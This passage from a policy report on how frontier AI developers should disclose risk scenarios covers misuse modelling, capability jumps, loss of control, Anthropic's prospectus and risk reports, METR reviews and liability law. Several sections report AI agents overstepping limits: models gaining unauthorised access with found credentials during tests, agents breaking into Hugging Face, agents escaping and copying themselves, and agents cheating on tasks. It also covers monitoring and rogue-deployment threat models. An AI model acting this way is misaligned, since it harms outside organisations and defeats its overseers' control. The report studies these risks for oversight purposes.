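| Expected damage per year | $2.5 million | $40 million | $640 million |

The highest total is 256 times the lowest, but if the errors are unrelated, all four figures are unlikely to be that wrong in the same direction. Some errors cancel out, so the uncertainty grows only with the square root of the number of estimates. With four estimates, the 90% range is a factor of 2^√4 = 4 either way, or $10 million to $160 million. This assumes that each figure is as likely to be half the best guess as double it. If the errors have a common cause, such as every expert underestimating the next model, the range will be wider and could approach the extremes in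 the table.

Even a rough model like this can help a developer compare safeguards. If a safeguard halved the share of groups that get through, it would halve the expected damage, whether the true figure was originally $10 million or $160 million, as long as attackers didn't respond by trying more often.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on one of them, a ransomware attack on smaller businesses. AI models playing the part of experts estimated its effect on all nine kinds of attack. In the ransomware case, the AI models' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the humans' estimate of how much AI increases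 the total risk could be more than ten times as high as the AI models'.

The human estimators also disagreed more about quantities as the imagined AI became more capable, which is discouraging for scenarios about capability jumps, since these concern models that don't exist yet. For two of the nine attacks, the results suggested that AI as of late 2025 reduced the risk. This was partly because the AI estimators gave narrower ranges than the figures they started from. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and say they published them so experts could see precisely where they disagree.

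One small test of the method was encouraging. The team secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities it sent a cybersecurity expert to review, and the expert objected to all three. But there was only one reviewer, and cybersecurity has a long record of incidents to compare estimates with, while loss of control has almost none. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-known failure. If a regulator had consulted an expert about escaped AI agents just after the Hugging Face hack, the expert might easily have given that incident too much weight.

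A mandate could reasonably require developers to give a range of expected damage from some kinds of misuse, along with their estimate for each step. A precise figure for loss of control, however, would give a false impression of knowledge.

### Planning without agreed dates

Developers would also have to decide when a capability might arrive. The nine experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed had widely varying views on AI progress to 2030 and little confidence in their ability to predict it. The paper's plausible outcomes for that year range from a plateau at roughly the 2025 level to AI that broadly surpasses human abilities.

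Two developers could use the same measurement, each cite a respectable source, and still prepare for very different models. The Government Office for Science, citing METR, reports that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. The OECD paper cites a longer-run trend in which the length doubles every seven months. Starting from 12 hours, the slower trend gives about 106 hours by December 2027, or less than three weeks of full-time work. The faster one gives about 1,900 hours, or nearly a year.

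Neither the OECD nor the Government Office for Science assigns probabilities to its scenarios. The Office argues that more data and calculation can't resolve this kind of uncertainty, and that scenarios are useful for finding plans that work in several futures.

Suppose a developer needs 12 months to complete a security upgrade, and its experts think the capability that makes the upgrade necessary could arrive in 9, 18 or 48 months. If the developer starts now, it will be exposed for three months in the fastest case and not at all in the others. If it waits a year, it will be exposed for 15 months in the fastest case and six in the middle one. An expert who expects 9 months and one who expects 18 can therefore agree to start now. The probability of each date would matter more if the upgrade were so expensive that finishing it three years early would be a serious waste.

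A developer can also tie its response to an event instead of a date. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing each measure of risk with a measure of how well the safeguards work. Once the risk measure reaches a set threshold, the safeguards must meet a matching standard, or the developer pauses until they do. People can still agree on what should happen at the threshold even if they disagree by decades about when AI will reach it.

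They may find it harder to agree on where the threshold should be. Campos and colleagues would derive it from a limit on acceptable risk, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Applying that limit requires an estimate of the probability. Without one, the threshold depends more on judgement, but a regulator could at least make developers state and defend their thresholds.

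### A template and three specimens

A useful template would have six parts: a trigger, a measurable indicator, the safeguards assumed to fail, the public harm, the effect on the business, and the response the developer commits to. The developer in the examples below is fictional, as are all the figures except one real starting point.

That starting point is Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The share rose by an average of just over four percentage points a month. At that rate, it would reach 75% around August 2027. Suppose the invented developer also starts at 26% and has planned its safeguards around the same rate. Its scenario is that the share instead reaches 75% in March 2027.

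| Capability jump | Specific version | Generic version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI leads 75% of our research in March 2027, five months earlier than we planned | AI may advance faster than we expect |
| Measurable indicator | Share of research tasks led by AI, in a random sample of 500 a month; 26% in August 2026 | We follow a range of metrics |
| Safeguards assumed to fail | Human review. Staff can check 2,000 changes to our training code a week, but AI would make 10,000. The automatic monitor won't be ready until August | Some safeguards may become less effective |
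| Public harm | Without a response, nobody would check 80% of the changes, and we could release a model that deceives its users without knowing it | Advanced AI could harm society |
| Effect on the business | Delaying our next model by five months would cost $2.5 billion in sales | Our results and reputation could suffer |
| Committed response | At 50%, we limit AI to 2,000 changes a week. At 75%, we stop training the next model until the monitor passes an outside test. The head of safety can order either step | We would adapt our approach as necessary |

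Any AI company could publish the generic version, but the specific one is awkward to publish because it shows that the developer might go five months without an adequate check on its own AI. A regulator could ask why the monitor won't be ready sooner, and an investor could ask whether the company has budgeted for the delay. Because the trigger has a date and a number, readers could also later compare the scenario with what happened.

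A developer could keep the indicator below 50% by counting more tasks as led by humans, so a regulator would have to define "led" and check a sample of the records. Murray and colleagues look for benchmarks that have room to rise, that researchers accept as meaningful and that are relevant to the risk. The share of research led by AI has room to rise and is clearly relevant, but developers have no accepted way to measure it yet.

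The sample misuse scenario reuses the hospital example, and the sample loss-of-control scenario uses the developer that cut its shutdown time from seven hours to four.

| Part | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Criminals use our model in attacks that shut down the computers of three hospital groups | 1,000 AI agents escape from a test environment and reach the internet |
| Measurable indicator | Share of outside testers' attempts that get past our safeguards, measured every quarter; now 2% | Hours from escape to complete shutdown in unannounced drills; now four |
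| Safeguards assumed to fail | The filter that blocks harmful requests, and the checks that keep banned users from returning | The isolation of the test environment, and the automatic alarm. Without the alarm, staff take five hours to notice the escape instead of two, so the shutdown takes seven |
| Public harm | Hospitals postpone 40,000 appointments, some of them urgent | After six hours, the agents copy themselves to other organisations' computers. We can't reliably estimate the damage after that |
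| Effect on the business | $200 million in legal claims, and the loss of hospital customers worth $60 million a year | We suspend all internal agents for two weeks, which delays our next model by a month |
| Committed response | Within 24 hours, we restrict the model's cybersecurity abilities to verified customers. We lift the restriction once outside testers succeed less than 1% of the time | We install a second alarm by April. Until a drill with the first alarm switched off takes less than six hours, we run at most 100 agents at a time |

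The loss-of-control specimen shows why developers should have to assume that particular safeguards fail. In an ordinary drill, the developer shuts the agents down in four hours, within the six it has. It finds that it would be an hour too late only when it assumes that the alarm fails. If the regulator chose which safeguards fail, developers couldn't leave out the failure that matters most, as BP did when it left out a blowout.

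In the specimen, the developer also admits that it can't estimate the damage after six hours. This makes the specimen less complete than one with an invented total, but more useful, because the regulator can see from it that the priority is to prevent the agents from copying themselves.

Some parts of the template are easier to check than others. A regulator can repeat the drill and confirm that the second alarm exists, but it can't confirm that hospitals would postpone 40,000 appointments, though it can ask how the developer arrived at that figure. In the United States, the parts on public harm and business effects would also be the most vulnerable to the objection that blocked SB 261, because they require developers to make predictions instead of reporting facts.

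For the answers to be comparable, the regulator would need to set the trigger, the safeguards that fail and the definition of each indicator. Developers would supply the rest. If each developer wrote its own trigger, one might choose 1,000 agents and another ten, and comparing their shutdown times would mean little.

A common scenario could also spread a common mistake, as the climate study did. If escaped agents needed only three hours to copy themselves, every developer that had prepared for six would be too slow. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing a version number and the reasoning behind each figure, as far as security allowed, and by revising the scenario whenever a much more capable model appeared. It could also ask for results at three, six and 12 hours. A developer that needs four hours to respond would pass at six and 12 but fail at three. Everyone could then see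 which developers were prepared for each speed, even if experts still disagreed about how fast the agents would be.

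## What frontier developers' existing risk disclosures reveal

No developer has to fill in a template of that kind, but some already write publicly about capability jumps, misuse and loss of control. Anthropic did so twice in 2026, in an August risk report and in the October prospectus for its share sale. The prospectus contains alarming warnings but apparently very little about what the company would do or lose if they came true. The risk report is far more specific, though mostly about models that already existed. Outside reviewers who saw unpublished evidence thought worse of Anthropic's monitoring than they would have if they had read only the public version.

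### Warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus for potential shareholders on 26 October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The rocket company SpaceX, which also develops the Grok chatbot, had used 38 of its more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. Length is a poor guide here too, since the section from the quantum computing company Quantinuum ran to 50,400 words.

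The most quoted sentence in Anthropic's SEC filing is oddly indirect. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, described the risk more plainly a few weeks before the filing, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to the website The State of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. An investor who read the filing's sentence on this risk would learn that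 some people at Anthropic are worried, but not how likely Hubinger thinks human extinction is.

The prospectus covers all three kinds of scenario:

| | What Anthropic told investors | What a worked scenario would add |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | Capabilities may advance faster than the company can develop and test safety measures, which could lead to incidents, regulation or a damaged reputation | Which safeguard would be late, by how long, and whether the next model would wait for it |
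| Misuse | Its best models could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons, and its safeguards "are incomplete" | How often testers get past the safeguards now, and what the company would restrict after a serious attack |
| Loss of control | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" | How quickly staff would notice and stop them, and what the shutdown would cost |

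In the passages that journalists and analysts picked out, Anthropic gave no dates, probabilities or dollar losses for any of these.

The passages on loss of control come closest to a scenario because they explain how it might happen. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore sabotage that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". A full scenario would also cover how much past research the staff would have to recheck and whether they could do it without Claude.

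Anthropic was most specific about past events. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight.

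Anthropic also described, step by step, how a financial disaster could unfold. According to Mills, the company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing and owes some of that money no matter how few customers it has. If it failed to meet certain obligations, it could default on other agreements too. It might then have to repay debts early and lose access to the computers it needs. This is most of a scenario, so the company can evidently write one when its contracts spell out the steps.

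The capability jump is an awkward subject for Anthropic because it is also the company's business plan. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic intends to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He also concludes that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Yet on the first day of trading, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe, according to *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026). Investors can't tell from these statements whether Anthropic would delay a model if a safeguard were late.

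SpaceX warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which are deliberately less restrained, carried a higher risk of explicit images, misinformation and harm to the company's reputation. This warning is specific to a product the company sells, but it concerns more everyday risks from misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, does not appear to have published a prospectus, so investors can't yet compare the two.

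### How investors and politicians responded

Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic sold them at $83 each, above the expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, and the shares rose 17% on their first day to close at $97.17.

The rise in the share price doesn't show that investors disbelieved the warnings. Anthropic's leaders had said similar things for years, so the prospectus contained little news. Extinction is also a strange risk to price. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who accepted the lower figure and cared only about returns might pay 10% less for the shares, a smaller change than their one-day rise. Even a 10% discount may be too large, because if AI destroyed humanity, no other investment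 would pay out either.

A disaster that people survived would matter more to shareholders, but shareholders would bear only part of the cost. Anthropic warned that the harm could exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. If an incident did $5 trillion of damage, shareholders in a company worth $1.5 trillion could lose at most $1.5 trillion, and other people would bear at least $3.5 trillion.

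Analysts mostly welcomed the warnings. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*, Lim (2026) quotes James Ooi of the brokerage Tiger Brokers, who thought the warnings showed that managers were aware of the risks. An analyst at Phillip Securities Research said the warnings would help investors assess risks that are hard to quantify, although she also expected more scrutiny from regulators. Kenneth Goh of UOB Kay Hian couldn't recall another major American prospectus with a warning of existential risk. The nearest precedent he offered was Uber's 2019 prospectus, in which the company disclosed that one of its self-driving cars had killed a pedestrian.

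Financial commentators asked harder questions about money. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Kitson, 2026) focuses on falling prices, rising bills and rivals that are catching up. The research firm PitchBook (2026) said in June that it would lower one of its scores for Anthropic if the prospectus contained no credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. None of the analysts in Lim's article made a similarly specific request about loss of control.

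On 27 October Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, wrote to Amodei about the risks disclosed in Anthropic's prospectus and asked for answers by 3 November. Her questions included whether Anthropic's safety controls matched its models' capabilities and how the share sale would affect the risks, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*. On the same day, three House Democrats asked Anthropic and four other companies for a list of incidents in which models had escaped control or someone had bypassed their safeguards, and for notice of any new incident within 48 hours.

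The letters show that people outside the financial markets read the warnings and wanted the details. But such letters have no legal force, and there was no public sign that Warren's letter delayed the sale, which went ahead on 19 November.

### What the risk reports add

Anthropic had already covered much of the same material for a more expert audience in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The 186-page report deals with three threats: misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It covers the models that existed on 15 July, including an unreleased one that the company considered slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer releases a model, so without this report the public might not have learned how capable the unreleased one was.

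The section on misalignment is an argument with eight main claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and considers it "very unlikely" that a model has a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It then examines whether its other defences would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned anyway. It thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if the misalignment were pervasive and nobody had noticed it.

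This last step is the closest thing to a loss-of-control scenario in any of these documents, because it assumes that one safeguard has failed and tests the rest. The claims also fit together in a way that readers can check. Suppose "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. There is then a 2% × 40% = 0.8% chance that such a model exists and would get past the defences. A reader who took the words to mean 5% and 50% would get 2.5%, about three times as much. (These percentages are invented.)

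Anthropic instead lists a capability jump as a limitation, noting that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". It is useful for readers to know that the conclusion might stop being true, but in a scenario analysis, the company would start from that possibility and work out what it should do next.

The tests that could detect a jump are also becoming less useful. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic said that its most concrete tests of automated research had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements in its models. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. At the same time, it changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to change a threshold, but readers need both versions to judge whether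 the new one is stricter or more lenient.

Anthropic also admitted to some embarrassing mistakes that few companies would publish if they didn't have to. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including a case where unmonitored agents with no restrictions had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also often exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

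Anthropic's risk disclosures owe little to SB 53. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025, after California's governor had signed the law but before it took effect, as practice for possible obligations under the company's own policy. They found the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, included a section on sabotage by AI. By August the company had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A company that treated these reports as a formality would be unlikely to report that its product had become more dangerous.

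### What METR saw that the public didn't

The evaluation organisation METR has reviewed several of these reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

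The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This reasoning makes the lack of a capability-jump scenario more serious. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, a sudden improvement could remove the main reason for the rating while the safeguards stayed the same. Anthropic's conclusion about July's models might then be correct but of little help in predicting the risk from next year's.

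The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view, even though it was unusually frank.

In November, METR published two further assessments, for which it had much greater access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The previous section suggested tying a developer's response to an event instead of a date. That works only if people can agree on whether the event has happened, and here two well-informed groups may not have. The review also came out almost four months after the date the report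 covered, which is a long delay for a warning.

The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

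Outside review can also improve what the public sees. After reviewing the automated research section of the February report, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public version in line with METR's revised review. Investors reading the prospectus had no comparable reviewer to request changes to its warnings about AI.

### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google

Safety frameworks address the same risks by setting thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined a critical level of AI self-improvement. One sign of it was a model that could bring about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

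That covers three of the template's six parts for a capability jump: a trigger, an indicator and a response. It is more definite than anything reported from Anthropic's prospectus. But OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A halt would hurt OpenAI's business most in that situation, so the commitment is weakest when the company would have the strongest reason to abandon it.

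Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It is more tentative about loss of control. Google proposed monitoring a model's written reasoning, but acknowledged that this might stop working once models could reason in ways people can't follow. What to do then was still a research question.

| Document | Capability jump | Misuse | Loss of control |
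|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | A warning | A warning, with an admission that safeguards are incomplete | A warning with a mechanism, and accounts of past incidents |
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | A threshold for automated research; sudden change listed as a limitation | A section on chemical and biological weapons | An argument that assumes some safeguards fail |
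| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | A numerical threshold and a promise to halt | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks | Mostly topics for research, without thresholds |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Thresholds for automated research | Thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | An exploratory approach based on monitoring |

Both frameworks predate SB 53's duties, which began in January 2026. The law made publishing and following a framework mandatory, but the companies had already decided most of the form their frameworks would take.

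### Candour and its limits

Anthropic has been more open than most companies in the climate reviews. It disclosed its models' break-ins alongside its warnings about autonomous AI, whereas some Australian companies left out weather that had already hurt them when they described their future risks. Anthropic also wrote that its own plans "are incomplete, may be outdated" and may fail. The cement maker seems unlikely to say the same about its plans for a high carbon price.

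Anthropic has a commercial reason to be frank, though. Ortutay notes that it courts business customers by emphasising safety, so the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways its main selling point. A developer that sells itself on speed or low prices would gain less from 93 pages of warnings. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore probably close to the most that developers will volunteer, and its rivals might well write less under the same rule.

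The contrast between Anthropic's two documents is more informative. It probably comes from their different purposes. Anthropic wrote both within three months, about similar risks and many of the same models, so a difference in the company's knowledge can't explain the contrast, and its character probably doesn't either. In risk factors, a company only has to name what could hurt it. In the risk report, Anthropic had to persuade sceptical experts, some of whom would see the internal version. If purpose explains the difference, lawmakers could get much better answers, even from the same developer, by changing what they ask and who reads the answers.

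Neither document seems to estimate what a safety emergency would cost the company, although a rough estimate would be easy to produce. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Withdrawing every model for a month would cost about $5.6 billion in sales, before counting any customers who didn't come back. Anthropic could have given a better figure for its most capable model alone and said at what point it would withdraw that model. Uncertainty about AI prevents anyone from giving a precise probability of disaster, but it doesn't explain the lack of a cost estimate.

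### Whether anyone saw the Hugging Face break-in coming

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes it possible to check whether earlier documents described anything similar.

The best match was a report from outside the companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on 19 May, two months before the break-in. It studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part voluntarily, and assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", roughly AI agents that run without their developer's knowledge or permission. According to the summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it very hard to stop. The agents had cheated in 16% of their successes on hard tasks.

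Anyone at OpenAI who read METR's findings had good reason to ask what would happen if agents broke the rules during a test. But METR did not fully predict the July break-in. Its main finding was about what agents could start, and the break-in also had a victim outside the company.

OpenAI's own framework covered the July break-in less well. The April 2025 version listed autonomous replication and undermining safeguards as research areas, which meant that OpenAI had set no thresholds for them. The company did track cybersecurity skills, which developers measure with tests like the one in July. But the framework dealt mainly with what the results of such a test would imply, and the break-in happened during the test.

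Scenario writers did reasonably well. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes an imagined model that could hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Because the company in the scenario was fictional, the AI Futures Project could describe its failures without embarrassing anyone or providing evidence for a lawsuit.

This kind of test is lenient because people can usually find a resemblance once they know what happened. To pass a stricter test, a document would have to name the safeguard that failed, the people harmed and the time the developer would need to respond. None of the documents seems to come close to passing. Of these three details, a developer could most easily have worked out the response time in advance.

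Anthropic's reports show another reason for the gap. Bowman and colleagues assessed the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and the August report also concentrates on catastrophes. The break-in was serious but not catastrophic, so a report of this kind could be accurate without mentioning such an event. A scenario mandate with SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk probably wouldn't cover such an event either. Lawmakers would need a lower threshold if they wanted scenarios to cover the smaller failures that are likely to come first.

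## Liability, dangerous detail and outside checks

A developer required to file a scenario report will consider how others could use it against the company. Investors could sue over a forecast that turned out wrong, and people harmed by a model could cite the report as proof that the developer foresaw the danger. Criminals could learn from it which safeguards fail. The law can reduce each of these risks, but every protection also gives the developer an excuse to disclose less, so someone outside the company has to check what it files.

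### The American safe harbour

Congress created a safe harbour in 1995 to reduce frivolous investor lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* gives a company two main defences. The company is protected if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the result differ. Even if it didn't, it is protected unless the investors prove that an executive officer who made or approved the statement knew it was false or misleading. Because either defence is enough, some lawyers think good warnings protect even a company that knew its forecast was false, but others disagree.

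Suppose a listed developer forecasts that delaying its next model by five months would cost $2.5 billion in sales, and the delay costs $6 billion. If the developer had warned that customers might switch permanently to a rival, and they did, investors who sued over the forecast would probably lose.

The safe harbour did not cover Anthropic's prospectus, because it applies only to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC and excludes initial public offerings. Anthropic could still rely on "bespeaks caution", a similar doctrine that judges developed. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that private companies can use it too. If Anthropic discloses no more about the cost of a safety emergency in its first annual report as a listed company than it did in the prospectus, fear of investor lawsuits probably wasn't the main reason for the omission.

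The statute would protect some parts of the scenario template better than others. The cost of a delay is a revenue projection and the committed response is a plan of management, so both should qualify. The four-hour shutdown in the last drill is a past fact, so the statute wouldn't protect the company if it reported it wrongly. An estimate that hospitals would postpone 40,000 appointments doesn't clearly fit any of the statute's categories, though the SEC could add one by rule. The statute doesn't cover anything in a company's financial statements, which gives the cement maker's lawyers another reason to keep its carbon scenarios out of its accounts.

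More seriously for AI, the safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits under federal securities law. It wouldn't stop the SEC, a state attorney general or a hospital from suing. It also creates no duty to update a forecast, so it wouldn't make a developer revise a scenario that its own models had made out of date.

### Why the warnings get longer

A company can't know which risk will come true, so it has a financial incentive to warn about all of them. If one more paragraph costs $1,000 in lawyers' time and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating a $100 million lawsuit, the paragraph has an expected value of $10,000 to the company. This calculation leaves out the time readers spend on the paragraph.

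The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, made a similar complaint in a February 2026 speech. Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) quotes him calling risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", full of generic hazards that companies list to qualify for the safe harbours. In 2020 the SEC had tried to shorten risk factor sections by requiring a summary of any that ran over 15 pages. According to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins Highlights State Competition and Disclosure Reform* (2026), many companies just added the summary to the long version.

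Atkins floated a standard set of common risks, published separately, that companies could refer to instead of repeating. He also floated a rule that a company isn't liable for leaving out the effects of widely publicised events that hit most companies. He said companies could focus on their own risks if they no longer had to list "nearly every conceivable contingency" (Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026)). The shared list would suit AI, because it could include statements such as "AI may advance faster than we expect". The liability rule would need an exception for frontier developers, because they might have caused the event.

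The word "meaningful" sets some limit on generic warnings, although some courts have read it generously. Pillsbury's *When Is a Cautionary Statement Not Meaningful* says that a warning about a "possible risk" isn't meaningful if the company knows the risk is already happening. So a warning that agents might escape wouldn't protect a developer that knew they already had.

A safe harbour doesn't guarantee candour either. The SEC reported in April 1997 that companies had not used the new protection to improve their forward-looking disclosures. FindLaw's *Securities Litigation* says this was because courts had offered little guidance on how the protection worked and companies still feared lawsuits under state law. The protection had been in place for only a year, but frontier developers would face both problems, and the state lawsuits could be much larger.

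Australia's protection is simpler and temporary. For financial years that start between 2025 and the end of 2027, only the regulator ASIC or a prosecutor can take a company to court over the scenario analysis in its sustainability report. Companies don't have to add warnings to qualify, though some attached disclaimers anyway. Temporary protection suits a new kind of analysis because companies can learn what a reasonable scenario looks like before private lawsuits begin. But companies may start disclosing less before the protection expires. A developer that expected lawsuits from 2028 might avoid publishing a figure in 2027 that it would have to repeat or explain a year later.

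### When a scenario becomes evidence

People harmed by an AI model would sue under other laws, and a frank scenario might help them. In many lawsuits over accidents, the victim has to show that the harm was foreseeable, meaning a reasonable company could have anticipated it. Suppose a developer reports in January that it would need seven hours to shut down 1,000 escaped agents. The developer changes nothing, and in June 1,000 agents escape and damage a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyer could use the report as strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

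California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may show how courts treat such warnings. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also quotes current and former employees who saw "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress would soon lead to a catastrophic loss of control.

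Company lawyers worry about this use of past warnings. But Bonta relies at least as much on OpenAI's conduct and its reassurances. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. On this theory, bland reassurances also carry legal risk. If OpenAI had published a scenario in which the isolation failed, the attack would have looked more foreseeable, but Bonta would have found it harder to argue that the company had misled anyone.

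*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seems to single it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That may be a fair complaint, but it also suggests the whole industry knew about the problem. The court has not yet decided whether Bonta is right.

A developer can't avoid liability just by not writing scenarios, because courts usually ask what a reasonable company would have anticipated. If a regulator gave every developer the same escape scenario, none of them could plausibly call an escape unforeseeable. They would then have less to lose by answering frankly, which is another reason for the regulator to write the scenario.

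The answer itself would remain sensitive if it included estimates of costs and benefits. In a well-known 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Say a developer puts the chance of a damaging escape at 4% a year and the damage at $500 million, an expected loss of $20 million. A second alarm would halve the risk, which is worth $10 million a year, and would cost $3 million. A developer that publishes these figures and doesn't buy the alarm has done the victim's sums. If it does buy the alarm, the same figures help to show that it took reasonable care. (California's suit against OpenAI rests on other legal grounds.)

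Lawmakers could limit the use of scenario reports in court. American courts generally don't accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule could stop victims from using a scenario report to prove that the developer could have foreseen the harm, while still letting them use it to show that the developer lied. But victims would lose good evidence, and the developer would have less reason to fix what it had found. A better rule might protect the admission of a weakness only until the date by which the developer promised to fix it.

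### Worst-case scenarios at chemical plants

American regulators have already had to decide how much of a company's worst-case analysis to publish. Under the Clean Air Act, plants that handle large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals must file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan includes an "off-site consequence analysis", which estimates how far an accidental release could spread and how many people live within that distance.

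The EPA standardised the worst case. For a toxic gas, the plant must assume that its largest vessel empties in ten minutes in a light wind and that any safeguards needing power or an operator don't work. A plant with a 20-tonne chlorine tank would therefore model a release of 2 tonnes a minute. This rule closely resembles an AI mandate in which the regulator chooses the trigger and which safeguards fail.

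Officials feared that terrorists would use an online database of these analyses to choose targets. On 5 August 1999, President Clinton signed a law that prohibited officials from disclosing the analyses to the public, according to EPA and FBI's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). The law also required the government to assess how much an online database would help criminals and how much public access would improve safety.

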